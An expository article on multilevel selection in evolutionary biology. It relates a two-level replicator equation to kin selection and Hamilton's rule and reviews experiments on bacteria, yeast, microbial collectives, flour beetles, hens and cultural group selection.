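The example also suggests why strong global selection can be harmful. Under DB, cooperation advances only when the defecting border group dies, which rarely happens if σ is large because that group has a high payoff. Under BD, the cooperative border group has to split, but its payoff is low, so a large σ mostly selects groups far from the border, whose copies replace groups like themselves.

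Selection inside groups complicates this, because cooperative groups now decay and other cooperative groups have to replace them. BD worked best at σ of about 1 to 2 if splitting created little variation, but at σ = 0 if splitting created a lot or if selection inside groups was weak. DB led to somewhat less cooperation than BD and always worked best at σ = 0.

As in the 2024 model by the same three researchers, one parameter sets how much variation splitting creates. At 1, members divide as if each had tossed a coin to choose a half. At 5, the highest value used, members with similar levels of cooperation often end up in the same half, as they might if groups split along family lines. More variation led to more cooperation under BD and DB but was not enough to sustain it under Bd.

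Groups can regain cooperators when they split, so the outcome does not depend on θ and the argument for the ceiling does not apply. But the simulations cannot show how far a population might exceed the ceiling, because the best group in this game is fully cooperative.

All of these models specify in advance what a group is. In *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model* (Hermsen, 2021), however, individuals move, help and compete only over certain distances, and colonies form by themselves if those distances are right. Defectors eventually ruin every colony, but altruism persists because more altruistic colonies reproduce more often.

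## Is this anything more than kin selection?

Many biologists would explain the survival of cooperation in these models by kin selection, without mentioning competition between groups. On their account, cooperation can spread when cooperators mostly help other cooperators, as tends to happen when neighbours are relatives. William Hamilton worked out this explanation in 1964, and Maynard Smith named it the same year.

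### Hamilton's rule

Suppose a behaviour lowers its bearer's reproduction by c and raises a recipient's by b. According to Hamilton's rule, it will spread if

rb > c

where r is the relatedness between the two. Full siblings have an r of 1/2, so a gene for giving up one offspring to help a sibling spreads only if the sibling gains more than two. Hamilton first defined r by shared ancestry. As Birch and Okasha (2015), in *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, explain, biologists now use it for any relevant genetic similarity between partners, whatever produced it.

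In a population divided into groups, r is the share of the variation in cooperation that lies between groups:

r = V / [x̄(1 − x̄)]

Here x̄ is again the average fraction of cooperators and V the variance of x between groups. In the first example, with groups of 80% and 20% cooperators, V is 0.09 and x̄(1 − x̄) is 0.25, so r is 0.36. The average cooperator lives in a group with 68% cooperators and the average defector in one with 32%, and the difference is also 0.36. With b = 3 and c = 1, Hamilton's rule requires r to exceed 1/3, which is equivalent to the condition on V in that example.

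### The rule inside the two-level equation

In Luo's model, with π(x) = 1 and G(x) = x, average cooperation rises at a given moment if

λ Var(x) > E[x(1 − x)]

The right-hand side equals x̄(1 − x̄) − V. Dividing both sides by x̄(1 − x̄) gives λr > 1 − r, or

r > 1/(1 + λ)

This is Hamilton's rule with c = 1 and b = 1 + λ. To see why, follow a single individual, with p = 1 for a cooperator and p = 0 for a defector. In a group of composition x, within-group selection makes its descendants multiply at rate x − p. Copying of the whole group adds λ(x − x̄). The sum is

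−p + (1 + λ)x − λx̄

So the cost of cooperating is 1, and the benefit of living entirely among cooperators instead of defectors is 1 + λ. The λ arises because the group is copied faster, and the 1 because cooperators are weaker competitors for places inside the group. In the donation game, the cost is c and the benefit is c + λ(b − c), which equals b when λ = 1.

The steady state provides a check, because average cooperation no longer changes there and the two sides should be equal. In the Beta(λ − θ, θ) distribution, V is θ(λ − θ)/[λ²(λ + 1)] and x̄(1 − x̄) is θ(λ − θ)/λ², so their ratio r is 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 4 and θ = 1, for example, r is 0.0375/0.1875 = 0.2.

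Relatedness in the steady state does not depend on the tail exponent θ. At λ = 4, it is 0.2 whether 1% or 99% of individuals cooperate. A biologist who measured relatedness could work out how strongly groups compete, but not how common cooperation is.

### Two ways to divide the same change

Some of the dispute between kin selection and group selection is about how to describe a change that both sides agree on. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2002), in *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations*, compare two descriptions. One lists the offspring of a cooperator and of a defector in each kind of group. The other lists each group's total output and the cooperators' share of it. In the first example, group A's 80 cooperators had 3.4 offspring each and its 20 defectors had 4.4 each. In the second description, the group had 360 offspring, of which 75.6% were cooperators.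 Either pair of numbers can be calculated from the other, so neither description contains more information. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith recommend switching between them because each makes different facts easy to see.

Multilevel selection theory divides the total change into a between-group part and a within-group part, while kin selection theory divides it into the cost to the individual and the benefit from its companions. The table shows both divisions for the steady-state distribution with λ = 4 and θ = 1, and for the same distribution at the moment when competition between groups stops.

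| Contribution to the rate of change of x̄ | λ = 4 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Between-group selection | +0.15 | 0 |
| Within-group selection | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| *Total* | *0* | *−0.15* |
| Benefit from companions | +0.1875 | +0.0375 |
| Cost to the individual | −0.1875 | −0.1875 |
| *Total* | *0* | *−0.15* |

Different ways of dividing selection into parts always give the same total, but they can disagree about the parts. At λ = 0 no group outgrows any other, yet an individual still gains from having cooperative companions, because they are easier to outcompete. Group selection is therefore present at λ = 0 if the term means that an individual's group affects its success, but absent if it means that some groups produce more than others. Shelton and Michod (2020) describe these two meanings as incompatible in *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality*.

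Dividing selection by group output can also give an awkward result. If fast deer survive better and some herds happen to contain more of them, those herds do better, and the Price equation attributes part of the change to selection between herds, even though an individual deer's survival may depend only on its own speed.

Birch and Okasha accept that kin selection and multilevel selection are formally equivalent, except that the multilevel version needs separate, non-overlapping groups. They suggest choosing the description that better matches the causes at work. Calling two individuals a group adds little if they meet only once, but selection plainly acts at two levels when a gene spreads inside an organism while harming it. They offer these judgments as intuitions and have no general test. The two-level equation seems closer to the gene example, since whole groups replace other groups.

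### Is relatedness always involved?

When Traulsen and Nowak published their model of splitting groups, they doubted that kin selection could explain it. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Group selection and kin selection*, then derived the model's exact rule from kin selection theory. Only the cost of helping counts in the first stage, when selection acts within the cooperator's own group. The full benefit counts in the second stage, when selection acts between groups, because relatedness within groups is 1.

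Lehmann and colleagues also built a model in which every individual reproduces once and dies, so that groups stay mixed. When there are many groups and little migration, relatedness r is about 1 − (n − 1)(1/m + 2μ), where μ is the fraction of individuals who migrate each generation. Cooperation again needs b/c > 1 + n/m + z, where z is now 2nμ. With 100 groups of ten and 0.5% of individuals migrating each generation, r is about 0.82 and b/c must exceed 1.2. Competition between groups is global in this model, so the cancellation effect does not arise.

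Kay, Keller and Lehmann (2020), in *The evolution of altruism and the serial rediscovery of the role of relatedness*, looked for exceptions in 195 widely read papers. Altruism evolved in the models of 89 papers, and 43 of those attributed it to something other than kin selection. In all 43, individuals reproduced and interacted locally, so those who helped each other were related. Kay and colleagues inspected each model's assumptions but did not calculate its costs and benefits. Their review is good evidence that relatedness was present in all 43 models, but it does not test whether relatedness alone would have predicted the results.

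Van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, separates kin selection from Hamilton's rule, though this debate often merges them. Kin selection is a process in which relatives are more likely than others to interact. Hamilton's rule is a formula for predicting the direction of change. The formula can fail when relatives interact, and it can work when partners resemble each other for some other reason.

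The disagreement is about what "kin selection" means. If the term requires shared ancestry, we can't tell from the two-level equation whether its groups evolve by kin selection, because the equation takes the differences between groups as an input and is the same whether families or like-minded strangers founded them. In the broader usage, any positive r is enough.

### Counting offspring or counting groups

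The success of a group is similarly ambiguous, since it can mean the number of offspring its members have or the number of groups that descend from it. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, discusses an example by Okasha. Groups A and B each have twelve offspring, but A's form four groups of three and B's form three groups of four. The two groups are equally successful if one counts individuals, but A is more successful if one counts groups.

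Gardner solves this by counting expected long-term genetic contribution, which biologists call reproductive value. Suppose the number of sites is fixed and every new group eventually fills one, whatever its initial size. All seven new groups then contribute equally, so A's long-term contribution is a third larger than B's, and an individual in a group of three has a higher reproductive value than one in a group of four. If every individual has the same reproductive value instead, a group of three contributes less than a group of four, and A and B tie. In both cases, adding up over individuals gives the same answer as adding up over groups.

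The two-level equation is written in terms of groups and Hamilton's rule in terms of individuals. But all groups in the equation have the same size, so the average of x over groups is also the fraction of individuals who cooperate.

In models like Simon's, where groups grow, shrink and split, the average over groups can differ from the average over individuals. For example, if 80% of a 90-member group and 20% of a ten-member group are cooperators, the average over groups is 50%, but 74% of individuals cooperate. One average could then rise while the other falls. Gardner also points out that when a group contains several classes, such as males and females, it may be impossible to combine their success into one meaningful number for the whole group, and reproductive value does not remove this difficulty. The two-level equation avoids it by having no classes.

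### When the benefit depends on the population

Birch and Okasha distinguish three versions of Hamilton's rule:

- In the special version, b and c are payoffs in a particular model. The rule is exact if benefits simply add up.
- In the general version, b and c are regression coefficients, the slopes of the plane that best fits everyone's reproduction. The rule is then always true.
- In the approximate version, which kin selection theorists use most, derivatives replace the slopes. This requires weak selection.

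In 2010 Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson wrote that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds", and Gardner and two colleagues replied that it needs no restrictive assumptions. Birch and Okasha argue that both statements are correct, because the first was about the special version of the rule and the second about the general version.

In Luo's model the versions coincide, because an individual's rate of increase is a linear function of p and x. The table instead uses the group payoff G(x) = x², so that each additional cooperator adds more than the last, with π(x) = 1 as before and λ = 2. It compares two populations with the same average cooperation and the same relatedness.

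| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 36% have 90% cooperators, 64% have 27.5% | 64% have 72.5% cooperators, 36% have 10% |
| Average cooperation | 50% | 50% |
| Relatedness, r | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Cost, c | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted benefit, b | 3.35 | 2.65 |
| rb | 1.21 | 0.95 |
| Average cooperation | Rises | Falls |

The general rule gives the right direction in both populations, but only because one fits b separately to each. Although cooperators do the same thing in both, Population 1 has some groups with very many cooperators, where an additional cooperator raises the group's payoff most. *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* makes the related point that traits that help only above a threshold number of altruists can spread at much lower relatedness than one would expect if every group were close to the average.

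Van Veelen, Allen and colleagues (2016) observe in *Inclusive Fitness* that no measurement can violate Hamilton's rule if b and c are regression coefficients. This general version of the rule is therefore a form of bookkeeping, like the Price equation. Its defenders value it for showing what different models have in common.

Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, proposes a way to recover some content. There are many rules like Hamilton's, each with different terms, and all of them are always true. The meaningful one is the rule whose coefficients stay constant as the population changes. For the example above it is

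r + 2r₂ > 1, where r₂ = Cov(x, x²) / [x̄(1 − x̄)]

The second kind of relatedness, r₂, is 0.423 in population 1 and 0.297 in population 2, so the left-hand side is again 1.21 and 0.95. This time the coefficients, 1 and 2, are the same for both populations.

Inclusive fitness is the sum of an individual's effects on its own and others' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. In *A simple model of group selection that cannot be analyzed with inclusive fitness*, van Veelen, Luo and Simon (2014) argue that, for a set of group selection models, inclusive fitness would always predict correctly only if the definition of relatedness changed continuously with the models' parameters. They argue that this would leave the word "relatedness" without meaning.

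This can happen in the two-level equation when the group payoff is curved. If G(x) = x^k, the direction of change depends on the covariance of x with x^k, so each value of k requires a different statistic. Hamilton's rule can keep one definition of r if b varies instead, as in the table. But b then has to be calculated from the whole distribution of groups, which is enough to find the direction of change without the rule.

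### Does relatedness predict what happens next?

The other limit that van Veelen, Luo and Simon describe applies even when the group payoff is linear. They argue that one can find a population's whole future by solving the two-level equation, but not by using inclusive fitness.

Applying Hamilton's rule requires the current value of r at every moment, and how r and the variance between groups change over time depends on the shape of the whole distribution. Two populations with the same r now can therefore have different values of r later.

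In Luo's model with λ = 4, cooperation rises whenever r exceeds 0.2. Two populations can both start with 50% cooperators and an r of 1/3 but have different mixes of groups. In one, groups are spread evenly from 0 to 100% cooperators. In the other, half of the groups have 78.9% cooperators and half have 21.1%. Cooperation initially rises at the same rate in both.

| Time | Evenly spread: cooperators | Evenly spread: r | Two types of group: cooperators | Two types of group: r |
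|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.33 | 50% | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 58% | 0.32 | 56% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 64% | 0.29 | 53% | 0.09 |
| 3 | 74% | 0.21 | 16% | 0.002 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.20 | 2% | Below 0.001 |

Hamilton's rule holds at every moment in both columns. In the population with two types of group, cooperation starts to fall exactly when r drops below 0.2, but the initial r does not predict this decline.

The rule can also mislead in the other direction. With evenly spread groups and λ = 1.5, the initial r of 0.33 is below the required 0.4, so cooperation falls at first. But because λ is above θ = 1, cooperation settles at 33% instead of disappearing.

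Kin selection theorists can fairly reply that the between-group and within-group parts of the change do no better, since those two numbers were also identical in the two populations at time 0. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith make this point about both of their descriptions. Like the Price equation, each covers one generation and needs a rule for how groups form to predict later generations. Birch and Marshall (2014), in *Queller's 'Separation Condition' Explained and Defended*, similarly defend the view that the two approaches share the same limitations, in reply to an earlier paper by van Veelen and others.

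One can also derive the full two-level equation without assigning fitness to groups, by tracking how many cooperators and defectors live in groups of each composition, using the individual rate of increase given above, and how each group's composition changes. The objection therefore shows that no single number, whether relatedness or the variance between groups, can replace the distribution of group compositions, but not that one must think in terms of groups.

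Relatedness predicts much more when something other than selection determines it. In Kimura's model, groups are finite, so chance differences in births make them diverge, while J migrants per generation make them more alike. If selection is weak, relatedness reaches about 1/(1 + 2J) long before average cooperation has changed much. Putting this value into Hamilton's rule gives g > 2Js, which is Kimura's exact condition for cooperators to take over. A biologist who knew J, g and s could therefore predict the long-run outcome without knowing the starting distribution.

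The two-level equation has no migration and no chance births, so only selection changes r. Weakening selection within and between groups by the same factor slows all change equally, so r never settles first. Velleret found relatedness much harder to describe in a two-level model of this kind, even under weak selection, and attributed this largely to the absence of movement between groups. Even with migration, the relatedness rule in *Two-level Fisher-Wright framework with selection and migration* (2011) predicts whether rare altruists will spread, but it does not in general predict the direction of change in a population that starts with many of them.

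## Has the trade-off been observed in living populations?

The conflict between selection within and between groups must be shown in living populations, whether it is described as kin selection or as competition between groups. Experimenters have looked for it mainly in microbes and in laboratory or farm animals, where they can build groups of known composition and measure the results. Field and historical evidence is harder to interpret.

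### Engineered bacteria

In *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009) engineered cooperating and defecting strains of *Escherichia coli*. The cooperators, called producers, make a small molecule that leaks out of the cell and switches on an antibiotic resistance gene in any cell it enters. The defectors, called non-producers, carry the resistance gene but don't make the molecule, so they depend on the producers when exposed to the antibiotic. The producers also make a fluorescent protein, which adds to their metabolic burden and lets the researchers count them.

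The researchers mixed the strains in twelve proportions, from no producers to all producers, and grew the mixtures in antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours. They repeated this 21 times. Non-producers outgrew producers in every mixture, but cultures that started with more producers ended up larger, with a correlation of 0.99 between the two. When the researchers pooled the ten mixed cultures, the overall share of producers was 10.5 percentage points higher than at the start. (In the example of Simpson's paradox with groups of 80% and 20% cooperators, the gain was less than one point.)

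The groups differed this much because the researchers had mixed them that way. To test whether chance could produce such differences, they diluted a half-and-half mixture and distributed it among 288 wells. The number of founding cells varied from well to well, averaging between 2.4 and 200 depending on the run. Producers gained overall only when this average was small. If every occupied well counts equally, relatedness r, the share of variation between groups, is about 0.51 with an average of 2.4 founders, 0.27 with 4.8, and 0.005 with 200.

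In a final experiment, the researchers started with 10% producers and repeated the cycle five times, pooling all the wells after each round and diluting the pool into new ones. With two to three founders per well, producers rose to more than 95%. The ratio of producers to non-producers therefore almost tripled in an average round.

This is consistent with Wilson's result that, when individuals settle at random, a trait spreads only if it raises its bearer's own number of offspring, because a founder's offspring here are all its descendants in the well. In a well with two founders, one founder's descendants may supply all or half of the molecule, so a founder that produces it can end up with more descendants than if it had not. In a well with 200 founders, one founder's contribution makes almost no difference, so producing the molecule leaves it with fewer descendants.

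The experiment shows that both forces exist and that changing the number of founders can reverse the outcome. It gives little information about the threshold λ* in the two-level equation, because the groups don't replicate. With an average of 2.4 founders per well and equal numbers of the two strains, about 23% of the occupied wells contain only producers. Because each round creates such wells again, the outcome doesn't depend on how many there were at the start, and the tail exponent θ has no role.

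The paradox also depends on how long the cultures grow. Chuang and colleagues note that it disappears if the cultures grow until they run out of resources, because a culture with 20% producers ends up about as large as one with 80%. The groups then contribute equally to the pool, as in the earlier example where each site had room for only 100 animals.

### Yeast that grow best in mixtures

All-producer cultures did best among these bacteria, so the shadow of lower-level selection, the limit that keeps a population from reaching a better mixed state, could not arise. The shadow requires some mixed groups to do better than all-producer groups. MacLean and colleagues found this in yeast, where some mixtures of invertase producers and non-producers yielded more cells than producers alone.

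The peak depends on the conditions, however. It appeared on agar plates with 2% sucrose. It did not appear on plates with 0.01% sucrose, where yeast cells waste little of their sugar, or in vigorously shaken flasks, where all cells have equal access to the sugar. Growth conditions can therefore determine whether a mixed culture or one made up entirely of producers does best.

The conflict within groups is also less clear in yeast than in the bacteria. MacLean and colleagues found that making invertase lowered fitness by 4%, but *Sucrose Utilization in Budding Yeast* reports a drop of only 0.35%, in cells that were forced to make it while growing on a little glucose. The same paper reports that producers gain on non-producers when the cells are sparse on a plate, because most non-producers are then too far from a producer to get much sugar. When the cells are dense, producers lose to non-producers.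 In the two-level equation, the defector's advantage π(x) depends only on the fraction of cooperators. In yeast it seems to depend on crowding as well, which changes as a culture grows.

It is uncertain how often wild yeast face this conflict. MacLean and colleagues write that about 10% of yeast strains make no invertase. Bozdag and Greig (2014), in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, examined 110 strains from natural habitats and found that every one made it. The only variants were three strains from sugary nectar, which made more than the others. Differences in invertase production may therefore reflect how much sucrose the yeasts' habitats contain rather than cheating. Very strong selection against defectors could also explain why the survey found none, but it found no evidence of such selection.

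The yeast experiments separately measured group payoff and competition within groups. Cultures did not compete with one another, so λ was effectively zero.

### Selecting microbes for a target mix

Many experimenters have instead selected between groups themselves. They grow a set of microbial communities, pick the one that performs best, and use it to start the next set. Lee, Shou and Park write in *The success of artificial selection for collective composition* that the results have often been unimpressive. They offer an explanation based on a mathematical model and simulations of each step of this procedure, not on an experiment.

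In the model, each of ten collectives starts with 1,000 cells, a mix of a fast-growing type and a slow-growing type that corresponds to cooperators. Slow cells mutate into fast ones at a small rate. The collectives grow for a fixed time, during which the fast type's share increases. The experimenter then picks the collective whose composition is closest to a target and draws ten new collectives of 1,000 cells from it.

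- A target of 90% fast cells works from any start.
- A target of 50% never works. Whatever the start, the collectives settle at about 70% fast cells.
- A target of 10% works only if the collectives already start with few enough fast cells. From a start of 45%, they drift to about 70%.

This happens because the fast type gains most when both types are common, as in the factor x(1 − x) of the replicator equation. A rough calculation without mutation reproduces the result. Collectives that start with 50% fast cells average 53.6% at the end of a cycle. They differ by chance, through the drawing of founders and cell division, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. The lowest of ten is typically 1.5 standard deviations, or 3.3 points, below the average. Selection between collectives therefore lowers the share of fast cells by slightly less than selection within them raises it.

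With 700 founder cells, the standard deviation is 2.6 points and the best of ten collectives recovers 3.9 points, which is enough to make up the loss. Lee and colleagues find that any target is reachable with about 700 founders or fewer. Above that number, intermediate targets become unreachable, and the unreachable range widens as the collectives get larger, until no target is reachable.

Adding collectives helps much less. Choosing the lowest of 100 collectives would recover about 5.4 points instead of 3.3. But the chosen collective has to grow about twice as long to provide founders for 100 new ones, and the fast type gains 6.9 points in that time.

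These results match what the two-level equation predicts for large groups. If the target is an even mix, collectives of only slow cells and of only fast cells miss it by the same amount, so G(1) = G(0) and the threshold λ* is infinite. The equation leaves out the chance differences that make the target reachable with 700 founders. The model supports the earlier suspicion that the shadow depends on groups being unable to regain cooperators, and it gives a size at which this starts to matter. That size holds for a growth advantage of 6% and would be smaller if the advantage were larger. Real bacteria grown under these rules might also compete for nutrients, which the model ignores.

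### Beetles and hens

In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade selected flour beetles by group, breeding some lines from the groups that had grown largest and others from the groups that had stayed smallest. According to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, after nine rounds of group selection, groups averaged 178 beetles in the lines selected for large groups and 20 in the lines selected for small groups.

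The same paper mentions signs that selection within groups opposed selection for large size. Flour beetles eat the eggs and pupae of their own species. A cannibal gets extra food, so cannibalism should spread within a group even as it shrinks the group. In the lines selected for small size, selection within and between groups would both have reduced group size. The ninefold difference therefore shows that selection between groups was strong enough to separate the lines quickly, but not how strong either kind of selection was by itself.

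Hens that share a cage peck and injure one another, and farmers trim their beaks to limit the damage. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, reports a breeding programme that started in 1982. Each cage held a family of hens with the same father, and Muir kept or rejected whole families for breeding instead of choosing the best individual layers.

| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
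|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen placed in a cage | 91 | 237 |

Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation, which surprised Muir. Better survival also explains most of the rise in eggs, since a hen in generation 6 lived about twice as long into the laying year as one in generation 2 but laid only about 1.3 times as many eggs per day.

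Muir's unselected comparison birds lived alone in their cages. By generation 6 their mortality was 9.1%, about the same as that of the selected birds in shared cages. Since no unselected birds lived in shared cages, better housing, feed or care could explain some of the fall in mortality, but a drop from 68% to 8.8% seems far too large for them to explain all of it.

The programme tests only one side of the trade-off. When the breeder selects whole cages, a hen gains few extra daughters by bullying her cagemates, so selection within the cage has little effect. In the two-level equation, Muir raised λ mainly by weakening competition between individuals. Cagemates were also at least half-sisters, so the result supports kin selection as much as group selection.

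Both experiments contradict the old view that selection between groups is always too weak to matter. *Experimental studies of group selection* (2000) reviews studies of natural and manipulated populations of plants, insects and birds, and reports that group selection occurred in all of them and was often as strong as individual selection. It also describes cases in which selecting individuals had the opposite of the intended effect. For example, breeding from the plants with the most leaf area produced plants with less. The selected traits involved interactions between individuals, so the largest plants were probably those that had held back their neighbours most, and their offspring grow poorly together.

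### Rabbits and ants

Outside the laboratory, nobody chooses which groups reproduce, so the evidence is closer to what the equation describes but harder to interpret. *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games* mentions two cases.

Myxomatosis, a viral disease of rabbits, became less deadly in Australia after people released it there. As in Luo's example of a virus, strains that replicate faster outcompete others inside a host but spread less well between hosts, so strains of intermediate virulence could do best overall. The decline in virulence fits this account, but it shows only the combined effect of selection within and between hosts, not the strength of each.

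The other is the ant *Pogonomyrmex californicus*, in which several unrelated queens can found a colony together. Aggressive queens that work alone have the advantage over individual rivals, while cooperative queens are better able to establish a shared nest. Nest density affects which advantage matters more. Because the queens are unrelated, shared ancestry cannot explain why they cooperate, though queens may still end up with partners like themselves for other reasons. Researchers can observe both the competition inside a nest and which nests survive, so the ants could in principle provide evidence that the virus does not.

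### Competition between human groups

Human habits and rules can spread through imitation as well as inheritance. Cultural group selection is the idea that practices spread because the groups that have them survive, grow or attract imitators more than other groups do. The important quantity for the two-level equation is how often one group replaces another.

In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used ethnographers' records of small societies in New Guinea to estimate how fast selection between groups could spread a practice. Between about 2% and 31% of groups disappeared each generation, depending on the region. They concluded that a single practice that benefits groups would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way, which is too slow to explain rapid cultural change.

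A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose 10% of the groups without a practice disappear each generation and groups with it never do. The odds in favour of groups with the practice then rise by 11% per generation, so these groups take about 42 generations, or about a thousand years, to go from 10% of all groups to 90%.

This assumes that the practice doesn't decay inside the groups. If the practice puts individuals who follow it at a disadvantage, it can persist under the equation only if its growth advantage between groups, here about 0.105 per generation, exceeds θ times the growth rate of rare defectors inside a cooperative group. With θ = 1, defectors could increase by at most about 0.4% per year. People can copy a neighbour's habit within weeks, so such a practice would need something to deter defection, such as punishment.

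The main weakness of the estimate is that it counts a group as having disappeared even if its practices survived. Defeated groups usually scattered, and the survivors took their habits with them into other groups. The records also seldom show that the winners won because of a particular practice. The growth advantage in the calculation is therefore closer to an upper limit, given the extinction rate used, than to a measurement.

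Zandee, Waring and Ringsmuth (2026), in *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism*, examined how rules against overuse might spread. They started from the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who identified features of communities that had managed to share a pasture, forest or fishery for a long time. Of these features, the paper covers clear boundaries around the group and around the resource, and monitoring of how much people take.

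This is also a simulation, not data on real societies. It places 500 agents on a grid of renewable resources. Restrained agents never take more than the resource can replace, and unrestrained agents take as much as they physically can. Agents fight over places, copy heavier neighbours and pass on their harvesting habits, their rules and a coloured group marker, with some mutation. In one setting, all agents share one resource. In the other, each agent uses its own patch, and its neighbours' patches if they allow it.

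| | One shared resource | Local resources |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Total collapse in every run, on average at step 123 | Population survives to step 1,000 in 98% of runs |
| Selection between groups favours restraint | In 29% of time intervals at most | In 96% of intervals |
| Selection within groups favours restraint | In 22% of intervals at most | In 12% of intervals |

(The percentages for local resources cover the first 500 steps of each run. Restraint had become dominant by about step 300.)

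With a single shared resource, every other group can use what a restrained group leaves behind, so restraint gives the group no advantage. This corresponds to G(1) being no higher than G(0) in the two-level equation, in which case no value of λ sustains cooperation. With local resources, a restrained group keeps the benefit, and between-group selection outweighs the loss inside groups. Agents with common boundaries, shared access and monitoring came to dominate.

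Zandee and colleagues measured the two forces with a version of the Price equation, which has the problem described earlier with the herds of fast deer. An agent that spares its own patch also benefits directly, and if such agents cluster, the method assigns some of that benefit to the group. The signs of the two components are informative, but the split between them doesn't prove that groups were the cause. The simulation also doesn't show how quickly real communities with good rules have replaced others.

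### How could one measure λ and θ?

The experiments on bacteria, yeast, beetles and hens all predate the two-level equation, so none was designed to estimate λ or θ. The more recent work on collectives and institutions uses its own models. Researchers could still estimate λ from the kind of data these studies collect.

In Luo's version of the equation, the growth rate of an individual's descendants falls by 1 if it cooperates and rises by 1 + λ if its group changes from all defectors to all cooperators (see the comparison with Hamilton's rule). A biologist could estimate both effects by recording many individuals' offspring and fitting the numbers to each individual's own type and its group's composition, a method field researchers call contextual analysis. The value of λ is then the gain from the group divided by the loss from cooperating, minus 1. If cooperating lowers an individual's growth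 by 0.02 per generation and living among cooperators raises it by 0.10, then λ is 0.10/0.02 − 1 = 4.

Because of the subtraction, λ is 0 when a study finds the group's effect to be exactly as large as the individual's. This is the case described earlier in which no group outgrows any other, so equal effects do not mean that the two levels of selection are equally strong. *Experimental studies of group selection* calls the two forces equally strong, but what this implies for λ depends on how each study measured them.

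Calculating the threshold λ* for a given θ requires only π(1) and G(1) − G(0). Chuang and colleagues recorded something close to both, since they tested pure cultures of each strain and a mixture with 95% producers.

Setting θ would be easier than measuring it. An experimenter with 288 wells could space their fractions of producers evenly from 0 to 1, so that θ is 1 down to a scale of about one well in 288. In a second set, the experimenter could make wells near full cooperation rarer, so that θ is 2. After each growth period, the experimenter would transfer unpooled samples of the wells to new plates, making more copies of the wells that had grown most.

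Suppose the odds in favour of non-producers rise by half in each round and λ is 1.5 in Luo's units. An all-producer well must then leave about 1.8 times as many copies per round as a well without producers. The equation predicts the following average shares of producers.

| | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 33% |
| After 7 rounds | 40% | 13% |
| In the long run | 33% | 0% |

The experiment could not run much longer than that. With θ = 2, the purest of 288 wells would start with about 6% non-producers and reach 50% in seven rounds, leaving no cooperative wells to copy. Each transfer would also need many thousands of cells. By the calculation for collectives, even 1,000 founders leave a spread of about two percentage points per round, so chance would soon create wells that the equation doesn't allow for. New mutations that stop producers from producing would also limit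 the experiment.

Testing the shadow of lower-level selection would require a pair of strains in which non-producers win at every composition but a mixed culture grows best. The engineered bacteria have only the first property, and the yeast on agar plates have only the second. An engineered strain might combine them, for example if the shared molecule were harmful in large amounts, so that a culture of producers alone made too much of it.
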